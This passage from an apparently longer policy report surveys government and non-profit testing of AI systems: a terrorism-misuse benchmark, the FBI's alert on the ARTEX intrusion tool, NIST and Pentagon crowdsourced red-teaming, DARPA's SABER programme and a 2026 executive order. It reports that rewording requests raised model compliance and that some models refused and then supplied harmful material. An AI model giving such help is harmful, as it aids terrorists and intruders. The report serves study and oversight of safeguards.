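The best evidence on what safety training holds back is a study by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, which West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published in July 2026. The non-profit's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the benchmark as independent and self-funded, so this was not a government test. DW notes, however, that the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports the organisation. Tech Against Terrorism also offers to help developers build its list of threats into their testing, which gives it some interest in finding a problem.

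The study tested 27 models with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search provides, a comparison that the GAO's test lacked. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the material, so a program that looked only for refusal wording would have scored those answers as safe.

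Two of the 27 were open models whose safety training someone had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These two could not have produced the overall result by themselves. If every model received the same number of requests, and every compliant answer from the stripped models gave uplift, the other 25 would still have given uplift in about 28% of their answers:

(27 × 1/3 − 0.89 − 1.00) / 25 ≈ 0.28

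Ordinary safety training blocked many harmful requests, but far from all of them, and refusal rates varied by topic. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or buying guns. Rewording a request without changing its technical content raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, came out safest, and two models from France's Mistral did worst among those with their safety training intact. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that the divide between open and closed models was not what mattered. That holds for people who use a model unaltered, but someone willing to alter one could remove Falcon3's safety training, leaving it much like the two stripped models, and could not do the same to Claude.

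The test was also easy, with a single question in English and no follow-up, whereas the GAO's investigators kept trying after refusals. The study covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list, so its averages could change as the rest are added.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, to automate break-ins since at least August. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert. ARTEX directs an AI model but doesn't contain one. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and connects either a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open one such as DeepSeek or GLM.

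Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI linked the tool to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. Attackers also used it in a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 downstream accounts, including those customers' accounts. The FBI later described the techniques as familiar ones that now run "at machine speed", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's follow-up notice in December.

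The alert supports some of what the laboratory tests suggested. On the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails for this kind of work. Attackers did not choose the most capable model available, so a lag of several months behind the best closed models evidently did not deter them.

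It is less clear how many of them had downloaded a model. DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, and a provider can cut off a customer. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access for more thefts. Those groups depended on a provider's servers, where monitoring could still catch them.

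ARTEX shows how little it achieves to withdraw a tool after release. Its developer, who said it was for authorised security testing, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate security teams.

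## Exercises with outside volunteers at NIST and the Pentagon

In October 2024 about 40 people spent two days in Arlington, Virginia, attacking AI systems for a NIST exercise. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. On 2 January 2025 the Pentagon announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had found over 800 possible problems with chatbots for military medicine. Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, ran both exercises with volunteers.

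### Where the format came from

The format dates from August 2023, when the AI Village at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, held its first public challenge to break generative AI. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reprints part of the report, which Humane Intelligence wrote with staff from the AI companies Cohere and Google. The team looked for broad patterns in participants' strategies and in how the systems performed, and showed the report to its government, corporate and civil-society partners before releasing it.

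NIST used a similar crowd in a more structured programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), the programme aims to improve how AI's risks and impacts are assessed. ARIA tests each application with a fixed list of prompts, with red teamers, and with people using it normally. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that human testers can reveal impacts "that are not known ahead of time".

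### The open qualifying round

The Arlington exercise was the second phase of ARIA's red teaming. The first ran online from September to 9 October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The volunteers attacked them in three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk:

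| Scenario | What volunteers tried to make the application do | Risk it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Reveal a plot twist or an ending | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that breaks the user's dietary rules | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | State false travel information with confidence | Confident falsehoods in general |

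Substitutes like these let NIST recruit the public without teaching anyone to extract dangerous material, and anyone who knows the show can recognise a spoiler. But developers train their models much harder to withhold help with weapons than to keep a plot twist secret. The spoiler test therefore measures how well an application follows a rule its developer added, and provides little evidence about the safeguards that the GAO's investigators faced.

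In ARIA, NIST counted a violation when an application released forbidden content or withheld permitted content. A system that refused every request would therefore fail, although it would get a perfect score in most tests of misuse.

Even with such simple subjects, the annotators who graded the conversations often could not decide whether the application had broken its rules. The appendices to the pilot report, NIST (2025), cover 508 conversations from all three kinds of testing. Of the annotators' 741 answers, 185 were yes, 445 were no and 111 (15%) were "unable to determine". Excluding the undecided answers, 29% were yes. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, 49 of 267 answers (18%) were yes. The two sets may cover different conversations, but if the conversations were similar, the apparent violation rate depended heavily on how the annotators applied the rules.

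NIST also combined the annotators' answers with the testers' own impressions into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application does not do its job properly. Its three worked examples show that attackers don't always bring out the worst in a system:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
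| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel application was the only one that scored worse in red teaming than in the other tests. The meal planner did worst on eight prepared questions, such as how to adapt a barbecue for someone with a nut allergy. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

### Two days in Arlington

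The organisers invited the qualifying round's top scorers to the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), held from 24 to 26 October. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, write that the red team came from the top 30. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* puts the number at around 40 AI researchers, though one of those invited had a doctorate in the humanities. In a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that participant mentions talking to staff from NIST, CISA and the White House science office, and to engineers from Microsoft and Meta.

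Companies applied to have their products tested, and the organisers chose four. The Decoder lists the targets:

- Llama, Meta's open-weight language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco

The volunteers worked in two teams, using an interface built for the exercise. They tried to produce failures in six categories of risk from AI 600-1, NIST's catalogue of generative AI risks. The catalogue covers dangers such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot. The failures included disclosures of personal data, guidance for cyberattacks and information about joining terrorist groups.

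The organisers also asked the volunteers to judge whether AI 600-1 was useful as a guide to red teaming. They reported that some categories were too vaguely defined to work with. A tester can easily tell whether a chatbot has disclosed somebody's address, but a tester looking for unhealthy attachment would have to decide how warm a reply must be to count, and whether a single reply is enough. Testers who set different thresholds could report different numbers of failures from the same conversations.

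Kennedy and colleagues make a similar criticism of the best-known lists of AI harms, which they consider too general to use without adapting them to the place and setting where people will use the system. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a third exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, on bias in nine countries and languages. A stereotype that is insulting in one of those countries may mean nothing in another, so a single American definition would have missed much of the bias the exercise was meant to find.

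### Why the report never appeared

The Arlington team completed a report, but NIST did not publish it. In *unofficial publication* (2025), the participant from the humanities pointed out that the date was January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

According to The Decoder's summary, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held back the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was hostility to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction.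 NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so there is no official explanation.

The political explanation is plausible but rests mostly on unnamed sources and on timing. The government evidently did not want to suppress the whole programme, since NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, under the Trump administration, and followed it with a planning manual in September 2026.

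A narrower version of that explanation is still plausible. The pilot dealt with recipes and spoilers, while the Arlington exercise assessed a list of risks that included disinformation. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the new administration ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Commercial caution could also have played a part, because everyone at the conference knew whose products the Arlington teams had attacked, whereas the pilot report's example scores identify applications only by letter.

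In October 2025, Kennedy et al. still attributed the exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thanked colleagues at NIST in their acknowledgements.

Company representatives attended, so the four developers could have started repairs without a published report. No one has said publicly whether they did. The lack of a published report was a greater loss to other developers, whose systems might have had the same flaws, and to agencies considering using AI 600-1 as a checklist. An anonymised version, like the reports CISA publishes on its network tests, would have helped both groups.

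### The hackathon in the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan also recommended that federal agencies hold an "AI hackathon" to crowdsource the search for vulnerabilities in AI systems, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes. The Decoder finds it ironic that the administration asked for the kind of test whose results had just disappeared. But the administration could consistently welcome a crowdsourced search for security flaws and dislike one for disinformation, if it objected to the categories of harm and not to the method.

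By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the hackathon had taken place. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations as completed by 27 August, 54 as partly carried out and 9 as in progress. The other 33 could not be verified from public information. Its account of government testing describes CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models and does not mention a hackathon. The government's *Presidential AI Challenge* is a separate contest in which students and teachers build or use AI. Gray Swan's October 2026 competition recruited a crowd to attack AI agents, but companies funded it.

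### The Pentagon's medical chatbots

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) commissioned its exercise to examine two possible uses of language models in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Its announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, calls both uses "prospective". The volunteers therefore tested whether popular models suited these planned uses before the military had a finished product to test.

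The participants, who came from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services, compared three well-known models. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the organisers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, 2025). The masking may not have been perfect, since a participant in the ARIA qualifying round remarked in *Red Teaming* that it was very easy to get a language model to reveal its "secret identity".

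Participants acted out realistic situations, such as summarising a record or asking for clinical advice, using fictional patients. This is closer to what ARIA calls field testing than to red teaming in the strict sense, since a doctor who wants an accurate summary is not an adversary. It still suits the risk, because a medical summary is most likely to hurt someone by leaving out an allergy, which can happen without an attacker.

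The department described the 800 findings as "potential vulnerabilities and biases", and the spokesperson added only that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military's health system. A clinician could look for such a bias by submitting a fictional case twice, changing only the patient's sex or age. A single difference between the two answers would prove little, because a language model can answer the same case differently each time. Establishing a bias takes many pairs, or many repetitions of one pair, and the department has not said how many of its findings had that much evidence.

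The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, use them to shape policy on generative AI, and write a playbook for other parts of the department to run their own exercises. Matthew Johnson, who led the work at the CDAO, called it a "pathfinder" that would generate a mass of test data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the Pentagon to go further and replace one-off evaluations with ongoing ones, including tests after it buys a system.

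A benchmark would allow the comparisons that a list of findings does not. It would also hold up better here than in security, where attackers invent new methods, because patients do not change their symptoms to defeat a chatbot. But the way the department collected its cases could make the comparison unfair. Suppose that four models each make mistakes on 10% of cases, independently of one another, and that the benchmark consists of every case on which at least one of the first three went wrong. The share of such cases is

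1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Each of the first three models would then fail 0.1 / 0.271, or about 37%, of the benchmark. The fourth would fail only 10% and look nearly four times as safe, although all four are equally good. The difference would be smaller if the models tended to make the same mistakes. The CDAO could avoid the problem by including cases that all three models handled well, in the same proportions as in a clinic.

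### What a crowd adds

The main argument for using volunteers is that they bring variety. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own red team tends to look for harms the company has already listed, and may know too much about the product to approach it as a stranger would. People from other professions and backgrounds try things that would not occur to the company's engineers. The participant from the humanities attributed this to "rhetorical expertise", since ordinary language is often enough to get around a model's safeguards. The same participant saw it as a real change that developers now had to worry about people with that skill.

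Professional knowledge is a separate advantage, and in medicine probably the larger one. An engineer could see nothing wrong with a fluent summary of a patient's notes, while a nurse would notice that it had merged two prescriptions. The GAO needed outside experts for the same reason, but it consulted them after its investigators had obtained the plans. In the Pentagon's exercise, the people asking the questions could also judge the answers, so they could follow up on an error as soon as they saw it.

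Kennedy and colleagues also point out that most people who can do expert red teaming at scale work for the large AI laboratories. Companies that build products on those laboratories' models often cannot afford their own testers and trust that the underlying model is safe. A publicly organised exercise gives them a red team. Three of the four Arlington targets came from companies far smaller than Meta, which supports the argument, but four places a year would help few companies.

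The 30 people in the Arlington group were the top 7% of 457, not a cross-section of the public. They had qualified by producing as many failures as they could in three scenarios. This selects for skill and persistence, but it favours people who can produce many failures quickly over someone who spends a week on one serious flaw. A two-day event is unlikely to produce a result like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined two software flaws that had looked harmless separately.

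### What the totals leave out

The published totals count every finding equally. A model that provides information about joining a terrorist group adds one to the total, and a chatbot that becomes too affectionate may also add one. Neither NIST nor the Pentagon has published a breakdown by severity, so a hospital reading a report of 800 potential problems would not know whether eight were dangerous and the rest were awkward phrases, or whether several hundred could each harm a patient.

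The totals also reflect how much work people did, and twice as many volunteers would probably have found more flaws in the same systems. The Pentagon's exercise produced about four findings per participant, and Arlington's produced between three and a half and five, depending on which headcount is right. The systems, tasks and testers had little in common, so the similarity may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how many reports a person can write in the time available.

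For this reason, nobody could measure progress by repeating the exercise. If participants at a second Arlington event had found 100 flaws, the explanation could have been safer systems, fewer participants or stricter counting by the organisers. Gray Swan's paid competition logged every attempt and scored most of them automatically, so it could report successes as a share of attempts. ARIA's questionnaire asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Those answers would give a rate, but it would depend on testers remembering their attempts and recognising their successes. The questionnaire also had to ask whether it had been obvious when an attack worked.

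A crowd can, however, provide an estimate of how much it has missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Two red teams that search the same system separately can do the same with flaws. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

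In an invented example, if Arlington's two teams had found 90 and 89 flaws, with 40 in common, they would have found 139 different flaws. The formula would give an estimated total of about 200, so the volunteers would have found most of them. If the teams had instead found 80 and 70, with only 11 in common, they would again have found 139 different flaws, but the estimated total would be about 509, and most would still be undiscovered. The formula works only if both teams attacked the same products without sharing results. It also tends to underestimate the total, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

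## DARPA's red team for military vehicles and drones

In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, began recruiting a red team to attack self-driving military vehicles and drones. The programme is called SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. These machines are much harder to attack realistically than the systems that volunteers tested from a keyboard in Arlington and in the Pentagon's test of medical chatbots, because the attacker has to cope with terrain, weather and a moving target. By early December 2026 at least three contractors had joined, but there was no clear public sign that the team had attacked anything yet.

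### Laboratory attacks and battlefield conditions

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI model's input can manipulate its behaviour. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, names three threats that later work confirmed: data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from), adversarial patches (physical objects that cause a model to make mistakes) and model stealing. Researchers have usually tested these attacks in simulations or under controlled conditions.

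DARPA's solicitation for the programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why such results may not carry over to war. Laboratory researchers often have the model's files and choose exactly what the model sees. An enemy would have to get access first, and would have little control over light, weather or movement. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on how well the attacks work, and leaves open whether they would work that well in practice.

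This is reasonable for a single attack, but an enemy could use several together. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different weaknesses "to cause real harm on the battlefield". CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined weaknesses in this way. Laboratory results may overstate the danger from each method while understating that of a combination.

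The Pentagon already has a procedure for testing the computer security of its weapons. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides for possible contractors (Bastian, 2025), divides it into six steps. In the last two, testers work with the system's owners to look for weaknesses, then attack the system as an enemy would. For AI, Bastian found only rough versions of the first three steps. The Pentagon also had no guidelines for certifying AI red teams, no suitable testing ground, and no adequate tools or tactics for the teams.

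Bastian's slides state that operational red teaming of AI "does not exist", while DARPA's web page refers to a "limited ability" to assess deployed systems. The web page's claim is easier to defend because outsiders can't rule out secret red teaming.

SABER's targets are ground vehicles and rotary-wing drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. They are a little less finished than the chatbots that the GAO tested, so their owners have a chance to fix problems before soldiers depend on them. The AI in these vehicles and drones is discriminative, which means it interprets data, such as by telling a rock from a bush. DARPA excluded generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, because it expects discriminative models to be widespread in the next generation of military systems. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian adds that industry's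 red teams concentrate on generative AI and neglect the older, discriminative kind.

### One team from several contractors

The red team consists of contractors and a government team. Most of the contractors develop attack methods, and one builds a toolkit that combines everyone's methods. The government team, which may include national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. Other participants in government research supply the vehicles and drones.

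The attack methods fall into four categories: physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare (using electromagnetic energy to interfere with equipment). Few companies are likely to be expert in all four. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that a group with only hacking skills would be competitive, because the agency would combine it with others.

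The team is allowed to hack into a system to reach its AI, but not to take over a vehicle's steering directly, because that would test ordinary computer security, for which the Pentagon already has a procedure. A real enemy would attack whichever part was weakest. A vehicle could do well in SABER and still be easy to stop by conventional hacking, so a buyer would need the results of both tests.

DARPA has not announced which vehicle the team will attack. In the FAQ, one applicant assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. DARPA has since completed RACER's final experiment, at Fort Irwin in California, and describes the technology as ready to hand over.

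### How much the attackers know

Under the solicitation, the team gets no passwords, hidden entry points or model files before it attacks. According to the FAQ, however, the team will get general information about each target, and the plan is to compare four levels of access, from white-box, where attackers can examine the model's inner workings, through grey-box and black-box to hidden-box, the most restricted.

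This comparison could be one of the programme's most useful results. If attacks succeed only when the team has the model's files, the army can protect its vehicles largely by guarding those files. It should still plan for losing them, since an enemy might capture a vehicle. If attacks succeed almost as often without the files, guarding them would give little protection.

The tests of chatbots could not measure how much access helps testers, because testers with different access examined different products for different purposes. SABER can vary access while keeping the vehicle the same. But a team that has studied a model's files cannot forget them, so DARPA would have to give each team the least access first or withhold the files from some attackers.

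The exercises will also test how easily defenders notice an attack. DARPA told applicants that it would judge the team partly by how it affects the decisions of a human "on-the-loop", who supervises the machine and can step in. An attack that fools the AI may achieve little if it makes the supervisor suspicious.

### The score

SABER has two exercises, one for ground vehicles and one for drones. Each lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment the team uses only existing tools, which provides a baseline. DARPA scores the team's effectiveness, *R*, with the formula

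*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. Performance means average speed for the ground vehicle and the share of successful missions for the drones. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *θ* reflect how much each of the three matters and add up to 1. DARPA's targets for *R* are 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

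To see how this works, suppose that performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each. A vehicle normally averages 10 km/h. In the first experiment, an attack slows it to 8 km/h, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. Then

*R* = 1 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54

The target for month nine is 40% higher, or about 2.15. The team could reach it in two ways, and the difference would matter a great deal to a commander. An attack could take the same time and money but slow the vehicle to 4.3 km/h, or it could still slow the vehicle only to 8 km/h but take about a quarter of the time and money.

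With these weights, the team could even beat its baseline by doing nothing. That would take no time and cost nothing, so *P* would be 1, *T* and *C* would be 0, and *R* would be 2, 30% above the baseline. DARPA would presumably not count that as an attack, and it can choose better weights. It also intends the metric to show trade-offs between damage, time and cost, so that the team finds a range of useful attacks. But readers of any future results will need all three components, because the combined score could be misleading.

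Bastian's slides describe 1/*R* as a proxy for security risk. But a lower value indicates greater risk, because 1/*R* falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging.

A rising score would also be weak evidence that a red team with the new tools can assess military AI better than a team without them, which is the programme's main hypothesis. By month nine the team will have had three earlier weeks of practice against the same target, so it might have improved even with its old tools. DARPA could check this by having the experienced team repeat some attacks with the old tools.

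Chance could also affect the drone results, because a week may not allow many flights. Suppose that nine out of ten undisturbed missions succeed, but only five out of ten under attack. If the attack had no effect and the 14 successes fell at random among the 20 flights, a gap at least this large in the attackers' favour would still occur about 7% of the time. Under the drones' measure, turning back and striking the wrong target also count equally as failed missions, although striking the wrong target is much worse.

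### Contractors and calendar

DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts came later. An award notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract to 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract the same month. Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May. Kitware leads work on physical attacks, and its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specialises in autonomous machines. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. It is not clear from the announcements which company will build the shared toolkit.

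DARPA has said the programme will last 24 months but has not published a confirmed start date. The table shows the planned calendar and the dates that would apply if the programme began with the February contracts.

| Stage | Place | If it began in November 2025 | If it began in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Contractors' own sites | November 2025 to February 2026 | February to May 2026 |
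| Ground vehicle exercise | Seattle | March to November 2026 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Drone exercise | West Point, New York | December 2026 to August 2027 | March to November 2027 |
| Final reports and hand-over | Contractors' own sites | September to October 2027 | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Even on the later schedule, the team should have finished three of its four experiments on the ground vehicle by the end of November 2026. The lack of public information could mean that the programme is running late or that DARPA is keeping the exercises secret.

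The armed services have not waited for the results before buying and testing autonomous systems. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps signed the contract in June 2026. It is worth nearly $20 million, and the vehicles are for use in air defence. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes an Army test at Fort Knox of robots that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks. No public information links that test to SABER.

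### From findings to defences

DARPA told SABER applicants that it was "not interested in defense" under this programme and that making the targets more robust was out of scope. The red team will share feedback with the targets' owners, but people outside the team will have to make any repairs.

DARPA intends to give its tools and procedures to several parts of the Defense Department, including the office that oversees operational testing, an Army office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command. They could then test AI systems before the military buys them and again after an update. Bastian hopes this will affect the "acquisition, testing, fielding, and sustainment" of AI throughout the department. However, SABER's published plans do not require anyone to delay a purchase because of the red team's findings.

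Commanders could also use the results to decide which jobs a machine is fit for. Bastian mentioned two for autonomous vehicles, carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. A vehicle that loses half its speed under attack might be acceptable for delivering non-urgent supplies but not for evacuating casualties. The Army wants soldiers and robots to fight in mixed formations, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that it must be able to trust the robots before fully deploying them.

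The findings will also go to DARPA's research partners. In the longer term, Bastian wants an AI agent that takes a description of a military system and recommends which attacks to try. This would make it cheaper to test each new version, but the military would have to guard the agent closely because an enemy could also use it to choose attacks.

### AI Forge

DARPA is funding research on defences through a separate programme, AI Forge. It announced the programme in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation, the main government funder of American university science outside medicine. University teams are to work with leading AI companies, which can provide the computing power and models that universities lack. One of the programme's three subjects is adversarial robustness, or how well an AI system keeps working when someone attacks it.

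DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for researchers, sets five problems in this area:

- making models resilient when someone has tampered with their training data
- defending AI systems against adversaries that probe them repeatedly and adapt
- keeping groups of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them
- protecting systems that go on learning after deployment
- measuring robustness well enough to support decisions about certification and use

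The fourth problem concerns machines that learn during a mission. DARPA considers this ability worth the security risks and asks researchers to reduce them. An enemy could exploit such a machine by feeding it misleading experience over a long period, so a red team's findings from before deployment might no longer apply.

The fifth problem is the most relevant to red teaming, because DARPA wants to turn red teams' findings into standard tests that others can repeat. The Pentagon could then use these tests to compare products and check whether a repair worked. But a certificate based only on standard tests could badly overstate a system's security, as AgentDojo's fixed attacks did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

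CAISI mainly advises on AI Forge. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for DARPA to lead such a programme with CAISI and NSF, and all three helped shape the research problems. They drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. NSF planned for a non-profit to run a forum that would fund and manage the projects from summer 2026. The guide is due for revision every six months, which is sensible given how fast the models change.

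AI Forge doesn't fully make up for SABER's lack of focus on defending AI systems. Much of its research concerns large generative models and agents, while SABER's vehicles and drones run small discriminative models. Work on tampered training data could help both kinds of model, but a defence for groups of AI agents may not help a single self-driving truck.

### Secrecy, state adversaries and ageing results

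Everyone who attends a SABER exercise needs at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. These restrictions are reasonable because publishing a weakness in a military vehicle would help an enemy, and the weakness may remain for years, whereas a company can update a chatbot for all its users at once. The main customers for the findings also have clearances, so secrecy does more harm to researchers and manufacturers outside the programme, who might repeat the same mistakes. DARPA could limit this harm by publishing results without methods, such as how much speed a vehicle lost at each level of access. Nobody could use those figures to build an attack, and the public would learn whether the laboratory results had exaggerated the danger.

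It is harder to judge how closely the team will resemble a hostile state. DARPA warned applicants that the budget was limited, and it excluded techniques classified above SECRET, which may include some of the best that the United States has. The formula also penalizes expensive attacks, although a government at war might gladly pay for one that worked. However, the team will have repeated chances to attack the same target and learn from the results, which an enemy might lack. As in the Gray Swan competition, a successful attack would be stronger evidence than a failed one, because a failure would show only that the team could not slow the vehicle with a modest budget and a few weeks in the field.

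Some findings will be out of date by the time the programme ends. DARPA's plans, published in March 2025, were for systems due to enter service "within one to three years", or by March 2028 at the latest. If the programme began in February 2026, it will finish in January 2028, when many of those systems could already be in service. Developers also retrain their models, and an attack that works on one version may fail against the next, as many did when Gray Swan retried them on a newer Gemini model.

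DARPA hopes that the team's tactics will remain useful after the models they were tested on are replaced. It chose two targets that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can come, and expects tactics that work on both to work on new systems. Two targets are too few to establish this, and they differ in so many ways that it would be hard to tell why an attack worked on one and failed on the other. The more general lessons may still last, because many of the weaknesses that Sinha and colleagues describe have no known fix, and a retrained model may keep them even if the original attack no longer works on it. The Army could check by rerunning SABER's toolkit after each update, if one of the bodies taking over the toolkit has the money and staff.

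## American testing before release, and the end of published results

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before other outsiders get them. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests. These decisions took tests of commercial products out of public view, whereas SABER's secrecy protects military vehicles.

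Companies were already submitting models for testing. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements then covered the five largest American developers. The order kept the arrangement voluntary but gave the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies.

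### Which models the order covers

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define the term. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science offices. The three agencies must also consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but the order does not mention CAISI or assign the testing to any particular agency.

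Only hacking ability determines whether the review covers a model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be reviewed. This is possible because models' abilities are uneven, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's were. CAISI might still test such a model, because its separate agreements with developers cover biological and chemical weapons.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports have often described them as coming before public release,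 so the public might wait considerably longer.

The partners get early access so that operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and water utilities, can strengthen their defences.

The order asks for a benchmark and does not mention red teaming or safeguards. A benchmark of hacking ability can show how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but not how easily a criminal could get past the filters on the finished product. The agencies may test safeguards anyway, but they have not published the details of the review.

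The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several ways a voluntary review could leave gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The briefing also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract hackers.

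### The power to stop a release

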